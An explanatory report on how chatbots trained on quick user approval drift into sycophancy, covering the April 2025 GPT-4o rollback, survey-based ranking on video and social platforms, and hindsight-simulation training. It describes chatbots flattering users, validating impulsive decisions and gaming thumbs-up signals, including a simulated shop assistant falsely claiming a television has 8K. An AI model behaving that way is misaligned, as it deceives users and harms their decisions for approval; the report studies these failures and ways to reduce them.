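# Replacing short-term approval with long-term wellbeing signals in chatbot training

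## How chatbots are trained on user approval and how that failed in April 2025

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train them further for conversation, partly using signs of approval such as which of two answers a person picks or whether a user clicks the thumbs-up under a reply. People give these judgments within seconds of reading, so they show that a reply pleased someone but not whether the advice was good or the person was better off a month later. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days, and it partly blamed its use of such judgments. Several proposals would replace or supplement quick approval with slower evidence about how users fare.

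### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model first learns, in pre-training, to continue text from a very large collection. It can then imitate a recipe, a legal brief or a forum argument, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it to do that in post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. The company first fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, so that it learns to respond in a similar way. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system scores them. The system then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

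The scores come from reward signals. A program can compute a few of these, for example by running a piece of code to see whether it works. OpenAI's signals also include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Programs cannot judge most of these qualities, and people cannot read every reply a model writes during training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a new reply would get. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a chatbot to produce replies that people, or a reward model imitating them, score highly.

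The judgments are often comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and a standard formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Under the formula, raters are equally likely to prefer A or B if the two have equal scores. A score about 0.41 higher for A corresponds to 60 out of 100 raters preferring it. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

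A click under a single reply doesn't compare it with another reply, so training on these clicks requires a slightly different method. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can give Meta AI's messages. They labelled a million replies by whether a user had given them a heart, then trained a model to estimate the probability that a new reply would get one.

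When a chatbot is trained on several signals at once, the developer sets their relative influence with weights. Han and colleagues at Meta trained three otherwise identical models with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart score. Adding the heart score reduced the relative influence of the other two signals, even though their weights stayed the same. The share of the total weight on helpfulness fell from 70% in the first model to 54% in the third, and helpfulness dropped as the weight on the heart score rose.

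### Where the clicks come in

Developers use immediate ratings in the reward signal, as Meta did with hearts, and to help decide which finished model to release. For the release decision, they run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. If training has pushed a model towards getting thumbs-up clicks, it will tend to do well on a test that counts them, regardless of how else training has changed it.

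Developers still have sensible reasons to rely on such ratings. Users provide them for free, and they are plentiful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and although only about one Meta AI message in a thousand receives a heart, Han and colleagues could train on 100,000 of them. Most importantly, each rating belongs to one reply. Reinforcement learning requires a signal of which responses to make more likely. A thumbs-up provides one, though imperfectly, since the user may be reacting to the whole conversation. If a user gradually stops using the product in the third week, that doesn't show which reply was responsible. This is one reason Han and colleagues caution that retention, meaning whether and how often users come back, is much harder to model.

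A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret.

### The pleasing reply and the useful one

Suppose a man tells a chatbot one Friday evening in spring that he will resign on Monday to sell his home-made hot sauce full time, and asks for help with the resignation letter. He has two months' rent saved and forty regular customers who each buy a bottle a month. The chatbot could congratulate him on his courage and write a warm letter. Or it could write the letter but first point out that forty bottles a month will not pay the rent, and suggest that he ask his employer for a four-day week until sales have grown. He may well prefer the first reply that evening and give it a thumbs-up. By August he may wish he had received the second, but the training data will already include his approval of the first.

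The first reply is sycophantic. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not justify. It ranges from confirming a wrong date because the user suggested it to telling someone who has behaved badly that they did the right thing. The wrong date is easier to catch because anyone can look it up.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the pattern in British monetary policy in the 1970s. Thumbs-up clicks may track good replies fairly well until a model is trained on them. Training then favours whatever gets more clicks. Accuracy does, but so do warmth and agreement, which a model can produce without knowing anything about the subject. A model that gets more clicks without giving better replies is gaming the signal, though the word doesn't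 imply intention.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. In their analysis, training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a number β sets how hard it pushes towards reward. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the results so they sum to one. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing replies have a larger multiplier, on average, than correcting ones.

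Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-uniform habit in the model. Suppose the 60–40 split above is a preference for agreeing replies over correcting ones, and the starting model produces each equally often. After training, the odds of agreement are 1.5 raised to the power β. At β = 1, the model agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. At β = 5 it agrees 88% of the time, and at β = 10, 98%. The effect is smaller when the starting model rarely endorses the falsehood, because training then has little to amplify.

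Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the top-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Rewards learned from human preferences therefore favoured the correction on most of these prompts. But the prompts had right answers that a careful rater could have known, whereas the hot-sauce seller's question does not have one in the same sense.

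They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person probably shares the mistake. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is this kind of rating.

### The update of 24–28 April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI had issued five major updates to it in about a year. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the fullest outside account of the April update. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes, picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on live users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which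 the company came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI says the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person between conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. Meta's weights show the same dilution on a small scale, but in OpenAI's case the added signal also tended to favour agreeable replies. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly.

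OpenAI called this an early assessment. The company published neither the weights nor a description of the primary signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the clicks and how much from the rest of the training. The Times was blunter, reporting that various teams examined HH after its release and concluded that they had weighted the exchanges users liked too heavily in training.

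Before the release, HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a candidate to catch problems that the metrics miss. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. The Times also reports that three employees recalled the team opening a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the worry about flattery stayed in the Slack channel and never reached a formal report, but they give different impressions of what the decision-makers could have known.

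The facts of OpenAI's decision are not in dispute. The update had done well in formal evaluations and in tests with users, but a few specialists had unfavourable impressions of it. They had no measurements to support those impressions because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

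The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints came right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. More seriously, many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to soften the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

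OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Yet GG was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had just called "too sycophant-y and annoying". GPT-5, a less validating default model, followed in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The count cannot show how many of these crises flattery caused, but it gives some idea of the harm that may result when a chatbot agrees with everything.

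Sycophancy has persisted since the episode, including in other developers' chatbots. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier had classified Claude's behaviour as sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

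### The measure that looked further ahead

HH did better on daily return as well as on clicks and preferences. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for the product team. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but clicks and preferences were only part of the evidence in HH's favor.

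A return visit seems like a more considered judgment than a thumbs-up because it takes at least a day to observe and requires the user's time. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the metric by saying that people come back to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people also come back to a product that makes them feel good about themselves, and return rates don't distinguish between these reasons.

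In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found, in experiments with 2,405 participants, that chatbot replies people rate highly can be bad for them. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked with the sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more inclined to bring similar questions back to it. Across the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. The sycophantic version would therefore have scored better on immediate ratings, and probably on return rates too, despite leaving people with worse judgment of their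 own conduct.

The experiment measured intentions to return, whereas OpenAI had counted actual returns. It also compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of the user's actions, with no neutral version. The sizes of the effects may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, but their direction is consistent with what happened with HH. Using Meta's data, Han and colleagues also found that people who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. This correlation might arise entirely because satisfied users both give more hearts and keep coming back. Even so, it makes retention a poor independent check on the clicks, since whatever increases one may well increase the other.

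A later measurement is better only if flattery influences it less than the earlier one, which depends on what the developer asks and whom. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction but did not specify how it would measure it. The three main options are delayed surveys, reported wellbeing and expert judgment. In delayed surveys, users answer a question about a past conversation hours or weeks later, when some of the consequences may have appeared. Reported wellbeing relies on people's own answers about their mood, loneliness, life satisfaction or functioning, usually on a tested questionnaire, rather than their opinion of the chatbot. With expert judgment, clinicians or other specialists, or a model that applies criteria they wrote, do the scoring instead of users.

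## How video and social platforms rank by survey answers

Video and social platforms had problems with short-term approval signals well before chatbot developers did. A recommendation system chooses which existing videos or posts to show each person, usually by predicting engagement (clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching). These signals are plentiful, but people also click on things that disappoint them and watch things they later regret. Several platforms therefore also use item-level surveys, which ask some users about one specific video or post. They then train a model to estimate how everyone else would have answered.

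### From clicks to valued watchtime

Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on YouTube's recommendations for more than a decade, described their development in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). In 2011 the company realised that people did not always watch the videos they clicked on. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage might click on a promising thumbnail, find a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and leave, but a system that counts clicks would still record this as a success.

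When YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss and seems to have benefited from the change. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) cite YouTube's report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Their paper came out of a one-day workshop where 18 people from seven major platforms and several research institutions shared what they knew.

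Watch time is also flawed because it includes hours that people wish they had spent differently. Goodrow mentions his own late nights watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never answer, so YouTube trained a model on the available ratings to predict the missing ones. To test the model, it compares the predictions with some real ratings kept out of the training data.

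YouTube's current guide for creators gives "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the system's two goals. YouTube lists survey responses as one signal among many, but doesn't give the signals' weights or specify what it means by "long-term."

Viewers may be satisfied with a video that teaches them something false. In a story carried by Arab News, Goodrow conceded that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things", including videos that call the moon landing a hoax. Fortune (2019) reported that loyal viewers of troubling channels also tend to give them very positive survey answers, which the Stanford researcher Becca Lewis compared to preaching to the choir.

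For news and information, YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge accuracy and authority under published guidelines, with doctors advising on health. It trains classifiers on these judgments and gives their output priority over viewers' satisfaction. In effect, YouTube relies on survey answers for music and entertainment but not for factual claims, and people ask chatbots about both.

### Who answers

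Surveys have an advantage over likes because a platform can question a random sample of users, whereas a small fraction of users often produce most of the likes and comments. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou and Renmin University, add that questionnaires record dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, and that respondents are not swayed by other users' answers. *USM* (2024) proposes in-feed surveys to catch bad experiences that are otherwise easy to miss, arguing that recommendation systems lean towards positive feedback because negative feedback is scarce.

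The rule for when the question appears can undo some of this advantage. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey on Kuaishou. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen, with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain, but only after a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but someone who hates a video at once and swipes it away is never asked. Meta has run surveys that also cover videos people skipped.

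Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Its survey answers are at least ten times rarer than hearts on Meta AI's messages.

The few people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 daily users and 1,000 occasional users about a video. Among the daily users, 100 answer and 80 of them are satisfied. Among the occasional users, 20 answer and 10 of them are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 90 out of 120, or 75%. To correct for this difference in who answers, the platform estimates each person's probability of answering, called a propensity, and weights each answer by the inverse of that probability. Each daily user's answer then represents 10 people, and each occasional user's represents 50. The weighted estimate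 is 1,300 satisfied people out of 2,000, or 65%.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, used a version of this method on surveys at Meta. They estimated how likely each person was to answer from their age, region, activity level and time on the platform. After weighting, people who answered and people who did not differed on average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every characteristic. The method can correct only for characteristics the platform has recorded. If bored users ignore the question more often than contented users of the same age and habits, the weighted results will still underrepresent bored users.

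### How the wording changes the answer

Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that asking people whether a post made them angry gave significantly different results from asking whether it would make people angry. They had found the same when comparing whether people liked a post with whether they thought it was good for the world. Several also said that it is hard to get any answer other than a four or a five on a five-point scale. Facebook's question about whether a post was "worth your time" was an easy standard to meet, and it did not separate posts that were somewhat worth it from posts that were very much so. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave satisfied viewers four answers to choose from. If YouTube's star ratings cluster at the top as other platforms' answers do, its four-star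 threshold for valued watchtime excludes little.

Even a blunt question can be useful. In 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content. This reduced views of misinformation by 12% over a 15-day test, even though the question does not mention truth. Answers to questions about single posts also change when the ranking changes, which answers to broad questions about satisfaction or wellbeing seldom do.

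Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. In an internal analysis from 2020, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, drew fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. Ranking by engagement would have done little to limit the reach of those posts.

Former employees have said that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Facebook may well have been right to demote those posts, but survey answers don't independently support a decision if the company selected the question for the answers it produces. A chatbot developer could likewise choose whichever wording made its model look best.

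### From a few answers to a ranking

Surveys cover videos that people have already seen, so to rank videos it might show next, a system uses a survey predictor, which estimates how a person would answer if asked about each one. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys in this way. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and real answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

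A correlation of 0.2 between predictions and survey answers accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers, so it is nearly useless for guessing how one person will rate one video. It is more useful for picking videos from a large pool. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring video out of 100 will have a prediction about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its expected rating is then 0.2 × 2.5, or half a standard deviation, above average. That gain is worthwhile for a platform that makes this choice every time someone scrolls.

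In January 2026, Meta described a newer predictor for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Every day the company asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers weight the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse and reduce the five-point scale to yes or no. They then train a small model to predict the answers from the main ranking system's existing predictions of user behaviour, along with features of the video and the viewer. The model can learn, for example, that a long watch with no like or follow often goes with low interest.

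Meta reports that the predictor matched people's answers 71.5% of the time, up from 59.5% for its earlier rules. Viewers confirmed 63.2% of the videos it marked as matches, up from 48.3%, and it found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. A model that always answered "no match" would then have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules. The new predictor beats such a model by about ten percentage points, but is still wrong about more than a quarter of the answers.

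Meta gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demotes those with low predicted interest. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. The improvement in ratings is partly circular if Meta measured it with the same survey question it used to train the predictor. The drop in violations does not depend on the survey, but it is much smaller.

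Kuaishou feeds survey answers into its ranking more directly, using a method borrowed from language models called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of items without a separate reward model, raising the score of the item a person preferred relative to the other. Li, He and colleagues built such pairs from questionnaire answers. Clicks and watch time vastly outnumber these answers and would have overwhelmed their effect on training, so the team gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which guides the main model. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent and the company's measure of seven-day retention by 0.04%. The researchers interpret the increase in viewing as sustained value for users, but a week is too short to distinguish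 that from a more absorbing feed.

### A question about coming back

Bakhshi and colleagues looked for a survey question that would predict whether people return to a platform. In December 2024 and January 2025, they ran three surveys in 18 countries, each with a different group of people. They asked how likely people were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one just shown, a question they call Retentive Relevance. The other questions were "Was this video worth your time?" and the question about interests that Meta also uses for Reels.

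They then trained models to predict whether each person would return the next day, defined as watching more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model used 28 days of activity, that day's activity, the person's reactions to the video, and details of the video and the person. The researchers added the answer to one survey question as an input and measured the improvement in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person who returned higher than one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

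| Information given to the model | Survey answers | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no survey | – | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 76,263 | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus match with interests | 58,872 | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with people who had little history on the platform, about whom Meta had little other information. The "worth your time" question made no significant difference, although its answers correlated fairly strongly (0.63) with answers to the question about returning.

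The winning question closely resembles the outcome it predicts. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" whatever she thought of the video. The baseline model accounts for her past habits, but she also knows things about tomorrow that her history doesn't show. The result doesn't make "worth your time" a bad question, since people may find a video worthwhile and still not return the next day. But a company that chose its surveys by how well they predicted return would discard that question. It would be left with a more expensive way to measure return, the metric on which HH, the sycophantic ChatGPT candidate, had done so well.

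To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a survey predictor that outputs p, the estimated probability that a person would call a return likely. They counted the top two answers as positive and the bottom two as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the predictor less accurate. They then adjusted each video's existing score:

- if p is above 0.76, new score = old score + α
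- if p is below 0.38, new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise the score stays the same

The researchers did not publish α and β. With values of 0.1 and 0.5, chosen here for illustration, videos with a p of 0.80 and 0.95 would each gain 0.1, a video at 0.60 would be unaffected, and one at 0.18 would lose 0.1. Every video above the upper threshold gets the same boost, however high its p. Meta also set a stricter standard for boosting than for demoting. It chose the upper threshold so that 80% of positive predictions would be correct, but accepted 60% for negative ones, so it would demote a fair number of videos people would have liked.

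In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%, while the rate of likes rose by 0.169%. The researchers also call these changes percentage points, which cannot be right for a count such as sessions per user. The fall in reports and "not interested" clicks is the most encouraging result, because people had fewer bad experiences as well as more visits.

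In the study, subtitled *Capturing Long-Term User Value in Recommendation Systems*, "long-term value" means that users come back the next day. In their 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues wrote about integrating "long-term user intent" into ranking. In the published version, they changed this to "forward-looking" intent and added that their results do not establish effects on users over longer periods.

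The length of a test can reverse its result. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking used for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. A two-week test would probably have been misleading in both cases.

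In one Meta project, answers about how well a video matched people's interests did not significantly help predict who would return. In another, the company says that ranking Reels by predicted answers to that question improved retention. Survey answers can therefore be poor predictors of who returns and still help a platform choose videos that bring people back. Only a live test can show whether using a question this way improves retention, so a chatbot developer should not reject a question just because its answers fail to predict who returns.

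### When the answers decide the whole feed

Platforms usually use survey answers to make small adjustments to a feed ranked mostly by engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined a feed ranked entirely by such answers. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

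Twitter's ranking satisfied people only slightly more than showing the newest tweets first. Participants wanted the tweets it selected slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the political ones less, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent", −1 for "no") and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's own selection, this feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and its tweets made readers happier. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's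 own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

This is close to what sycophancy looks like in a chatbot. People had time to consider each tweet, and their answers still screened out much of the disagreement. A more reflective question can reduce the influence of outrage without reducing people's preference for agreement. However, when Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. Both feeds were simulated from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A real platform would have many more to choose from, perhaps including polite disagreement that people would welcome.

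Quick signals such as likes and replies also differ in how well they reflect people's values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. They compared the values people professed, such as caring or tradition, with those expressed in the posts on their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to fit their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's ranking promoted tended to go against them, at −0.15. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well. The posts they replied to fitted barely or not at all, and among Democrats went slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

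The engagement data came from only 149 people, and the researchers have not shown that replies cause the mismatch. If replies do cause it, X would have served its users better by relying on their likes. Chatbot developers who treat a further message as a sign of success could make a similar mistake, since people also write back to correct errors.

### From choosing videos to writing replies

Much of the platforms' method would work for a chatbot. A developer could ask a random sample of users about a particular reply, weight the answers for nonresponse, and train a model to predict them. The developer could then use this as a reward model, giving its output a modest weight alongside the other reward signals. Its training data would include some people who never click thumbs up or down. Smaller companies might collect too few answers, however. At Kuaishou's rates, a chatbot that wrote ten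 million replies a day would collect fewer than a thousand answers a day.

The predictor for a chatbot would need different inputs. Thousands of people may watch the same video, so Meta can use their reactions to it as well as its predictions of engagement. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's reply, so the predictor would have to work mainly from the text of the conversation, which a language model can read in full. This might make it better or worse than the platforms' predictors, and their accuracy figures are of little help in judging which.

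Copying the timing of these surveys would be a mistake for chatbot developers. Kuaishou deliberately asks about the immediate experience of a video, and Meta asks straight afterwards so that people do not have to rely on memory. That suits entertainment, where most of the value lies in the watching, but advice succeeds or fails later. If a chatbot had praised the hot-sauce seller's plan and then asked whether the conversation had been worth his time, he would probably have said yes. The survey would have a better question and a more representative group of respondents, but it would still collect immediate ratings. YouTube came a little closer to a delayed survey when it asked people about videos they had watched in the past week.

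A more basic difference is that a platform picks among items that other people have made, while a chatbot writes the item that the user rates. If YouTube's predictor overrates a certain style of video, the system can recommend only the videos in that style that exist. Creators do adapt to what a ranking rewards. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for American identity groups, largely by reposting material that had already drawn high engagement. But people have to notice what works and then produce it, whereas a chatbot in training keeps writing new replies, and the reward can steer it towards ones unlike any that a surveyed user has read. The calculation about picking the best of 100 videos assumes that predictions are as reliable at the top of the range as elsewhere, which a developer can't assume for text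 that training has shaped to score well.

Mistakes are also easier to undo in a ranking. Meta can set α and β to zero and the same videos will appear in their old order. A developer that has trained a habit into a chatbot has to retrain it or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A developer could stay closer to the platforms' approach by having the chatbot write several replies and showing the one with the best predicted survey answer. This would leave the model unchanged, but the chatbot would have to write several replies for each one a user sees. Selection would still favour flattery if the predictor scored flattering replies higher, as in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

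## Asking users to judge again once the outcome is known

Suppose a man wants to quit his job to sell hot sauce, and he gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for encouraging him and helping with his resignation letter. He can already judge whether the letter is well written, but whether resigning was a good idea depends on the summer's sales. That part of his rating is a forecast, and much of the information behind it came from the chatbot. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by giving advice that will turn out better or, usually more easily, by making the user more hopeful about the advice it gives.

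If the same man rated the conversation in August, he would know the sales instead of having to guess. That would be a hindsight rating, which a person gives after seeing how the advice turned out. A delayed survey produces a hindsight rating only if the user knows the outcome by then. On Saturday morning, for example, he would not yet know the sales and would be as hopeful as before.

### Two ways to value a conversation

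Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this argument into mathematics. They start from the benefit a user actually gets in the period after the chat:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

The chat ends at step k, and N is the number of later steps that count. At step t, the state of the world is s_t and the user's action is a_t. The user's preferences are θ, and r is the real benefit of that step to someone with those preferences, not a reward model's score. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

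Nobody knows U when the chat ends, so any estimate has to average over possibilities. Let EU(s_k, z_k; θ) be the average of U if the world is in state s_k and the user leaves the chat in state of mind z_k, which affects what he or she does next. The two values are then:

Foresight value = E[EU(s_k, z_k; θ)], with s_k drawn from b(s_k | z_k)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s_k, z_k; θ)], with s_k drawn from P(s_k | w_k)

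E is an average over the possible states. In the foresight value, the probabilities of those states come from b, the user's beliefs, which depend on z_k and therefore on what the chatbot said. In the hindsight value, they come from P, the output of a world model, a program that predicts what will happen. The world model uses information w_k, from which the researchers exclude the conversation, for example by leaving it out of the program's prompt. The chatbot can still influence what the user does, since z_k appears in both formulas, but it can't make a bad product look better in the world model's predictions.

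Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The listing for the cheapest set doesn't mention resolution, and 30% of such sets have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells her that the set has 8K, she becomes 95% sure of it and buys the set. The foresight value, based on her belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The hindsight value, based on the 30% chance in the world model, is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot instead tells her that the listing doesn't mention resolution, she buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore favours claiming that the set has 8K, while training on hindsight favours the honest answer.

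Liang and colleagues show that when an evaluator compares two chatbots after N steps, the error is at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst possible single step. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 9R if the evaluator sees no later steps, as in ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 3.1R after ten steps and 0.05R after fifty. The guarantee is of little use if the important consequences come after the evaluation.

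### The shopping experiments

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad advice in order to study it raises ethical problems. The researchers therefore simulated the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A simulated customer with one firm requirement talks to a shop's chatbot.
2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves.
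3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. Knowing this, the customer compares the experience with one at a second shop and picks the better.
5. Fine-tuning makes the preferred replies more likely, either through a reward model or directly with DPO, the method Kuaishou adapted for its video rankings.

Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, served as both the customer and the world model. The researchers used 10,000 of its comparisons to train each of two much smaller chatbots. Every product had a price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer had to ask the chatbot for these details, since only the chatbot could see the whole list.

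The researchers measured the customer's true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other scored 0.77.

In simulation, training one of the chatbots on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training with hindsight gave lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

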